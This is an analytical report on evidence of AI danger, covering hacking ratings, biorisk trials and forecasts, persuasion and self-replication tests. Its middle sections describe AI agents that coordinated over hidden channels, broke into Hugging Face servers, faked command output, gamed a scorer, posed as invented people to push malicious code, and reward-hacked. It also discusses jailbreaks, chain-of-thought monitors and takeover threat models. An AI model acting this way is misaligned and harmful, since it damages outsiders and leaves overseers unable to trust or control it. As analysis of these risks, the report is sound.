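OpenAI rates its own models for dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met this standard. In September it made Astra its first model with a Critical rating, and in November it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

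OpenAI's rating is weak evidence unless outsiders confirm it, because the company rated its own model. A company might exaggerate a model's abilities to impress customers and investors, or understate them to avoid the precautions that a high rating requires.

Constantin reports that AISI thought the Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for both models. The results fit the second part of the definition well, since the models were given a single goal and devised their own attacks on a hardened target. However, no one was actively defending the target, and the setup error helped the models.

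The first part has less support. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes tests on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium and 39% on hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, Elite. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels may not match what is difficult for a machine. Still, a model that solves no Elite challenges may not be able to exploit flaws of every severity in critical systems.

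Outside testing depends on developers' cooperation. AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and without its safeguards, only because OpenAI gave it access. If a developer refused, outsiders would have to wait for the release and then test a model whose safeguards block many of their requests.

### Helping to make a biological weapon

A biological weapon could do much more harm than a hacking attack, because a virus can spread far beyond where somebody releases it.

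Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how that likelihood would change if AI reached various abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

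The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems with virology experiments. Over ten years, these yearly risks add up to about 3% and 14%. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

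The experts' first estimate, an overall risk of 0.3%, should have included the possibility that AI would pass the test early. If the risk is 1.5% when AI passes, the chance of its passing in time can be at most 20%, even assuming no risk otherwise. This is only a rough check, because a group's median answers need not fit together exactly. The experts thought an early pass was unlikely, so their answers were reasonably consistent. But once o3 had passed, their figures implied a risk of about 1.5%.

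o3's score showed that AI had reached a specific ability years earlier than experts predicted. The same experts had said beforehand that this ability would multiply the risk by five, which makes the result look like strong support for the argument from surprise. But the score could not show whether they were right about how much the ability would raise the risk.

### What happened in the laboratory

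The best evidence on the second comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use both the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received no laboratory training apart from safety instruction.

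The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) did so. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

However, the trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means language models could have cut a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

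Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also split the work into 22 steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they combined all the tasks in an analysis planned after the trial, they estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is less trustworthy than the main result because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data can find patterns that are due only to chance.

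The participants found the models less useful than they had hoped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. But they often got the details wrong on a task that required analysing genetic sequences, and beginners may not have been able to spot the mistakes.

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 27% success rate with language models, or about 21 people. Only four succeeded, which was also a surprise, but a reassuring one. The virologists expected 40% and were the furthest off.

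When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The institute carried out this survey after o3 had passed the virology test, yet the median starting estimate was still 0.3%. It had not risen fivefold to 1.5%, as the earlier experts had predicted. The two surveys involved different groups and defined an outbreak slightly differently, so they are not strictly comparable. Some people in the later survey may not have heard about o3's result, or they may have trusted the test less than the first group had.

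### How the forecasts and the trial can both be right

The virology test measured how well a model answers precise questions from experts, while the laboratory trial measured what beginners can do at the bench with a model's help. A beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. A model could answer every test question correctly and still fail to get an unskilled person through those steps.

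People with several years of training may be more likely than beginners to benefit from AI. They already have the manual skills and may be stuck on the sort of problem the virology test covers. The trial included almost nobody like this, so it provides little evidence about how much AI would help them. There are far fewer of them than beginners, but each is much closer to being able to do harm.

Laboratory work is also only one part of a biological attack. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models an attack as a series of stages, and says future AI systems might help with planning as well as with the science. Modest help at several stages can add up. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of four stages, an attack would be almost four times as likely to succeed, but a trial of laboratory skills would detect only one of those four increases. However, large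 gains in the laboratory achieve little if an attacker is bound to fail at another stage. The forecasters seem to have reasoned this way, since they said their estimate of the outbreak risk would roughly double if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed.

The trial's models are now more than a year old. The forecasters expected only 7% of beginners with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have often underestimated AI, although this group had just overestimated it. Models have become more knowledgeable since 2025, but if beginners fail mostly because they lack hands-on practice, better models may not help them much, and only another trial could settle whether they do.

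So it is reasonable to think that AI has somewhat raised the risk of a biological attack, but o3's test score is not proof of a fivefold increase.

### Persuasion and self-replication

Persuasion could contribute to mass harm if AI systems talked people into helping with an attack, or manipulated enough people to change how a country is governed. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people often tell researchers they have changed their minds without acting on it.

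But giving money to a cause is a much smaller step than betraying an employer or joining a plot. People in a study have also agreed to take part, whereas most voters would ignore a long message from a stranger. The greater danger may be scale, since one system can hold millions of conversations at once. A study of individual conversations can't show what happens when rival campaigns all use the same tools or people learn to distrust them.

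An AI system self-replicates when it copies itself onto computers its developers don't control. This ability matters to the argument that AI could escape because it would make a system much harder to switch off. In 2025 AISI tested models in simulated settings on parts of the process, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. The best models managed many of the simpler tasks but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

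Those results are old for this field. The Zero Energy tests suggest that newer models would be much better at breaking into other people's computers, but AISI did not ask them to copy themselves. A leading model also needs a lot of expensive hardware to run, and the hardware's owners would probably notice if someone else used it. Success at the separate steps is a reason to watch for self-replication, but it doesn't show that a model could complete them all while people tried to stop it.

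### From tests to attacks

All the evidence so far comes from tests, surveys and a trial, and a high score on a test does not itself cause harm. To do damage with a model's hacking ability, an attacker must get the model to cooperate, find a way into the target and evade its defenders. Many dangerous technologies have existed for years without anyone using them on a large scale.

Hackers, however, have already used AI in real attacks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. According to Engadget, some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one such attack.

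"AI-assisted" can describe a criminal who asks a chatbot to fix the spelling in a fraudulent email or a model that carries out the whole attack, so these incidents don't show that AI made the attacks possible. The known damage is also far short of a catastrophe. Losing a welfare department's website for a week can cause real hardship, but the department recovers. An attack that killed large numbers of people would probably have to disable something like a power grid for a long time, and nobody has tested on a cyber range whether a model could do that against operators working to restore it.

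Waiting for real cases would be a poor way to measure the risk from biological weapons. A major human-caused epidemic would occur about once in three centuries at the experts' figure of 0.3% a year, and about once in 67 years at 1.5%. Several years without one would be likely at either rate, so we could not use them to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

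A model that can find security flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how defenders can use AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. Defenders have already reported large advances in finding flaws with recent models.

Low costs should help defenders too. If a model can break into a company's network for $168, the company can pay the same amount to run the attack itself first and see what the model finds. The company also has advantages that an outsider lacks, such as full access to its own systems and permission to test them openly.

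An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender has to repair it on every affected machine without breaking anything that depends on it. The NCSC now tells organisations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, and to take offline any old system that they can't monitor or update. A bank can probably do this, but a small hospital with a scanner that runs on ten-year-old software may not be able to. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that become more vulnerable. AI could therefore make the best-run organisations safer and still increase the total damage.

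Developers can also give defenders an advantage by making their models refuse to help attackers. OpenAI says that in its own tests GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a determined attacker will try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give him a 59% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI watches high-risk accounts more closely, so he might lose his account before he succeeded.

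Such safeguards work only while a model stays on its developer's computers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them. Help Net Security quotes Haigh as saying that open models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and that models as good at hacking as Astra will probably be openly available during 2027. Defenders therefore have a short period to use the best tools while attackers face some restrictions.

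Biological defenses take longer to deploy than software updates. Developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, and a virus spreads in the meantime. Prevention therefore matters more, and the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study thought it could work well. They put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4%, close to their baseline, if leading models also had to stay proprietary with strong protection against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic genetic material had to screen their customers and orders. The first condition will be hard to meet if open models remain only a few months behind. Screening would still work, because it doesn't depend on which model the customer used.

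## Do AI systems act against their developers' wishes?

A tool that does only what its users tell it to do is as dangerous as its users. People have long experience with such tools, including very dangerous ones. Explosives, for example, have killed huge numbers of people, but they don't pursue goals of their own. If AI systems were equally passive, criminals and armies could still misuse their hacking skills, as they can misuse other powerful technologies, and governments could respond with laws, policing and better security. An AI system that pursues something nobody asked for adds a risk that remains even when every user means well. Evidence that AI systems tend to do this therefore bears more directly on whether AI is uniquely dangerous than evidence of their capabilities does.

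Disposition is also harder to measure than ability. A tester can find out whether a model can break into a network by telling it to try, but that test doesn't show what the model does unasked. Much of the evidence comes from accidents and from experiments with unexpected results.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Developers shape a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples, and they rely on the model to apply what it learns sensibly in new situations. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with a security flaw and no warning. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI, but when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model open questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave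 humanity, praised Nazi leaders or gave dangerous advice.

About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were of this kind. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. The original model gave almost no such answers. In a control experiment, the user in the examples said he needed insecure code for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. So flawed code alone did not produce the effect. The examples apparently had to show an assistant acting against its user's interests.

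The team also checked whether other researchers would have predicted this. Before publishing, they showed researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Few other surprising findings about AI behaviour have a record of what researchers expected before the results came out.

Later work suggests that the effect, called emergent misalignment, occurs in more than one model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments that produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports, in three families of models from different companies. The altered models can still refuse plainly harmful requests, so they differ from models that have been tricked into obeying. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues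 (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but that some questions get much worse answers than others. A model's internal activity on reading a question, measured before the fine-tuning, helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards, so developers may learn to anticipate the effect.

People disagreed about whether the discovery was bad news. Yudkowsky said he would not have predicted it, but called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He reasoned that if training a model to write bad code also makes it cruel, then good behaviours must be linked inside it, and training it to do some things well might improve the rest. Researchers at OpenAI soon found that training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the damage. The experiments are good evidence that developers can't reliably foresee what disposition their training will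 produce, but much weaker evidence that they can't correct a bad one once they notice it. Also, the models had only given nasty answers in a chat.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI systems did real damage to Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data and had nothing to do with the systems' task. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking problems. In each problem, the model gets a program with a flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work autonomously with access to a computer. It intended each agent to work separately from the others and without the internet.

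METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

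Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of the problems, so they didn't need to steal the answers. However, they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Most of the attackers were looking for information about this scorer. The investigators examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 mentioned learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, while 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks without the attack by handing it in.

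Records published in August show that many agents noted in their chain of thought, the reasoning that current models write out as they work, that the attack was outside their task. One added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part. In July, Fortune (2026) had written that the agents might not even have considered the work to be cheating, and had quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The August records support the employee's statement better than Fortune's suggestion.

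A few agents refused to join the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called it "clearly unethical". In another exchange, an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of some data to request access, but dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. So the agents' ethical training still had some effect, but it didn't prevent the break-in. In about 1,300 agents' records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

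Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed that a few agents had got out separately and gone looking for answer keys. She had underestimated the number of agents and how much they communicated, and she was wrong about their motive. She had also not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help others, or to try to falsify their records. She thought the incident was more than 50% of the way from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover, by a route that begins with agents taking over the AI company itself.

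That estimate is hard to assess, because nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. The remaining steps include some of the hardest, such as staying hidden for months from people who are searching. These agents made little effort to hide from people, and Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have tried harder to hide if they had been concerned with human investigators rather than a scorer, so the next group might give less warning.

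The falsified records also limit what anyone can know about the incident. In about 7% of the records, an agent had made the computer appear to run one command while it ran another, or had altered the output. All the cases the investigators found were small trials. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but the investigators found altered output in the records OpenAI gave them. The two may be referring to different logs. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, even though it was one of the two models involved. They caught it making errors and judging other agents too charitably, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

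Human mistakes also made the attack possible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced an alarm to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop it. The alarm that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. The argument from surprising progress depends on defences failing, and here they failed at a leading developer that was testing for this kind of skill.

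### Fake people on the internet

Later that month, agents from two companies attacked outsiders during a British government test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

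In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In several cases, though, AISI thought harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on an alert human.

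AISI had seen models look for unintended routes before, but did not expect behaviour this extensive or severe. It had not told the agents to leave strangers alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models that developers had already trained to behave well. AISI is also unsure to what extent the agent believed the situation was fictional. An agent that thinks it is deceiving a game character has a less worrying disposition than one that knows it is deceiving a person, although the maintainer would be deceived either way.

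The results differed a great deal between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. These percentages are rough because most of the actions belonged to one connected episode and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some of the other models may also have been too weak to try anything so elaborate. Still, if the test conditions alone had caused the behaviour, the models' results should have been more alike.

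### Faulty tests, test scores or aims of their own

Some observers blame the people who set up the tests. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the July attack a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and would prefer a dry accident report to a story about agents "giddy with excitement". He is right that the language can mislead. The agents' messages to one another about sacrifice and the collective are poor evidence of anything like loyalty, because models learn to write from people.

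Strong evidence suggests that the test itself contributed. Of the 898 ExploitGym problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the problems but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one. Agents that were allowed to reason more were also more likely to find the board. At AISI, a mistake in some of the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve by permitted means.

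But impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, because AISI found that in some runs the agents went beyond their task even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. The behaviour also wasn't confined to hacking tests. OpenAI traced the first attempts to May, when one agent had a spreadsheet to complete and another needed a file about proteins. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis, sent it heavy traffic and tried without success to exploit a note-taking tool. He guesses that the agents were training on research tasks. People often find at work that a task is impossible, and an employee who can't open a file is supposed to say so. A faulty test may explain why the agents got stuck, but not why they responded by breaking into somebody else's computers.

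Training explains more of this. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If cheating earns a high score, training strengthens cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI found that it had happened. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program from scratch obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. Cheating and probing of the surrounding systems became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such behavior "genie behavior", after the spirit in stories who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

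Over-eager pursuit of a score explains most of what the agents wrote, but some ran experiments to help the others that were likely to ruin their own tasks. Many of them had concluded that they had already failed, which helps explain why they did this. OpenAI also trains its models to work in teams, and it believes that this habit spread to situations where it had not allowed teamwork, much as the lesson from the insecure code spread beyond its original setting.

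The most alarming possibility is that the agents had aims of their own, which would outlast the task and which they would hide from people. A few findings suggest this, including that 66 of the 100 agents examined mentioned a broader interest in shared equipment or login details, which are useful for almost any purpose. But nearly everything the agents did related to the test. One leading agent seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection to its problem. OpenAI and the outside investigators both found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers, although the investigators warned that their search could have missed some.

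Experiments could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give the same agents solvable problems, with clear limits and a permitted way to give up. If the break-ins stopped, the faulty test was probably the main cause. Researchers could also tell agents partway through that their score is final. An agent pursuing only the score should then stop collecting passwords. If it kept going, and did so across unrelated tasks, it would seem much more likely to have an aim of its own. Agents that behaved well only when they believed someone was watching would be even stronger evidence of this.

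OpenAI has run something close to the first experiment. It measured how often a model attacked outside systems during ExploitGym, first with the bare instructions used for research and then with the instructions and software that customers get. With the customer setup, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This preliminary result suggests that the disposition depends heavily on circumstances. That is reassuring for customers, but less so for everyone else, because people who run a stolen or freely downloadable model choose its instructions.

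Good behaviour in a repaired test can't settle the matter on its own, because a system with hidden aims might recognise the test and behave, so its training history matters too. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has partly answered the first question. The second matters more for the risk of catastrophe, but it was outside the scope of the August investigation, and nobody knows what agents willing to break into a company for a test score would have refused to do.

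After the attack, OpenAI changed its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. So the problem had persisted after the July test in a model intended for the public, though OpenAI caught it in testing before release.

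### Surprises in the other direction

Some surprises about AI's behaviour have been reassuring, such as language models' grasp of human values. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett said that early theorists had thought it very hard to specify what people value in a form that a computer could apply. He argued that GPT-4 could already do much of this, because it could judge from a description of a plan whether people would find the result acceptable about as well as an ordinary person could. Barnett concluded that part of the problem had proved easier than expected and that the pessimists should have become more hopeful.

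Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that a machine can understand human values without caring about them. Barnett answered that he had never denied this. He was arguing that developers now had a system that could tell good outcomes from bad well enough to help train and supervise other systems. Critics doubted that this evaluator would stay reliable once a powerful system began searching for plans that the evaluator would mistakenly rate as good.

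The events of July 2026 partly support each side. The agents wrote that the attack was unauthorised and then carried it out, so understanding what developers want isn't enough to make an AI do it. But Barnett's judge also exists, because OpenAI uses AI to monitor other models' chains of thought and flag misbehaviour. OpenAI says that the current version of its monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, had it been running on those tests. The company reached this conclusion after improving the monitor with the incident in mind, so the next incident may be harder to catch. The critics can point out that the agents spent days trying to fool an automatic judge. However, they failed partly because that judge didn't exist, and they never tried to disguise their chains of thought, which are what the real monitors read.

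There are other signs that developers can correct bad dispositions. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI systems carrying out research themselves had mitigated ten alignment failures. If methods like theirs work widely, faster AI progress would also speed up the repairs. But researchers can only assign these systems failures they have noticed, and OpenAI did not understand until July what its agents had been doing in May.

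AISI saw no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing, even though huge numbers of people use these models every day. In September Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its systems as "low". That rating is compatible with the incidents, which caused no known lasting harm. But Anthropic was judging its own products, and one of them took most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's test.

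## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Fast progress is usually weak evidence that a technology is dangerous, but it is stronger evidence when the technology itself is causing the speed. Vaccines and nuclear reactors don't do the research that improves them. Engineers do use computers to design faster computers, but people still do most of the thinking, which limits how fast the work can go. AI systems that do AI research could remove that limit, and progress might then become too fast for the people who are supposed to control it.

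The cause of an acceleration therefore matters as much as its size. A company that doubles its pace by spending more will slow down when the money runs short, whereas one that does so by having its models do more of the research may speed up further when the models improve.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its conclusions on 5 November. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and code, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

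METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 times is wider because METR also allowed for doubts about the index.

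Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks that, given these models, no one can defend the argument that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. He says someone looking only at released models could still make that argument.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Staff told METR that AI mainly helps human researchers and does not yet do much of the research by itself. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

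Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admitted the public must trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a plausible reason, but readers still can't tell whether the hidden evidence is strong. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, which makes it more credible than Anthropic would be on its own.

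Anthropic's position has shifted. In September, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document describing the model's abilities and risks), but left open whether the pace of progress had doubled. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

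McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR believed that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

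### Cotra's calculation

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Her calculation starts from effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose that each used to supply half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must supply three halves of the old total for overall growth to double, so they must improve three times as fast. More generally, if algorithms used to supply a share s of the growth:

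required speed-up of algorithmic progress = 1 + 1/s

A share of two thirds gives 2.5 times. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because she is unsure how much progress has accelerated and how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

The next step concerns the researchers. They can't improve algorithms by thought alone, because they need computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

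algorithmic progress ∝ labour^a × experiment compute^(1−a)

The exponent a is the weight of labour. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so a is one half. If AI changes only labour, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress 2 times faster therefore requires a 4-fold speed-up in labour, and making it 3 times faster requires a 9-fold speed-up.

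Finally, she allows for diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in computing power made up for this. Now researchers are using up the easy ideas about twice as fast, or faster, while the human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate. AI has to make up the difference, so its contribution must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that the speed-up in labour may now need to be about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain.

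Cotra compares a speed-up of 10 to living ten days for every day that passes outside, with everybody reading, thinking and typing ten times as fast. Having ten times as many researchers would rarely achieve as much, because they would have to coordinate.

The result is very sensitive to the weight of labour. Before diminishing returns, the required speed-up in labour is:

| Weight of labour (a) | If algorithms improve 2 times as fast | If algorithms improve 3 times as fast |
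|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 27 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 81 |

If labour matters much less than experiments, there is reason to doubt that AI has doubled the pace, because the required speed-up in researchers' work would be hard to believe. For example, if labour's weight is one third and AI makes researchers 10 times as fast, algorithms improve only about 2.2 times as fast, and overall progress is about 1.6 times as fast. That is still within METR's range.

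METR's uncertainty about the overall pace matters just as much. Suppose AI caused 80% of the acceleration, algorithms used to supply half of the growth, and labour has a weight of one half. Researchers would then have to be about 2.2 times as fast to produce an overall speed-up of 1.3 times, and almost 18 times as fast to produce one of 3 times. Cotra's figure of 10 is reasonable if progress has doubled, but METR's evidence is also compatible with a much smaller one.

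The formula also assumes that faster thinking can always make up for scarce computing power. But a researcher who thinks ten times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish. AI could help by choosing better experiments, but if some experiments are unavoidable, extra labour eventually stops helping.

### How much faster do researchers feel?

Cotra points out that Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up close to her estimate. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

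METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and a faster individual doesn't necessarily mean a faster company. Even if AI did part of a job instantly, the whole job would go 12 times as fast only if the rest took at most one twelfth of the original time. In a 40-hour week, that leaves a little over three hours for every meeting, decision and delay that AI can't shorten. Employees may have been thinking only of the tasks they give to AI.

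People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it made them faster. Today's tools are far better, so the trial is poor evidence about their effect, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase still implies researchers were more than twice as productive. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which may be generous because AI-written code is often longer than it needs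 to be. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### OpenAI's smaller increase

OpenAI published its own figures on 18 November. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that progress on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. The 17% increase is smaller than the low end of METR's range for Anthropic.

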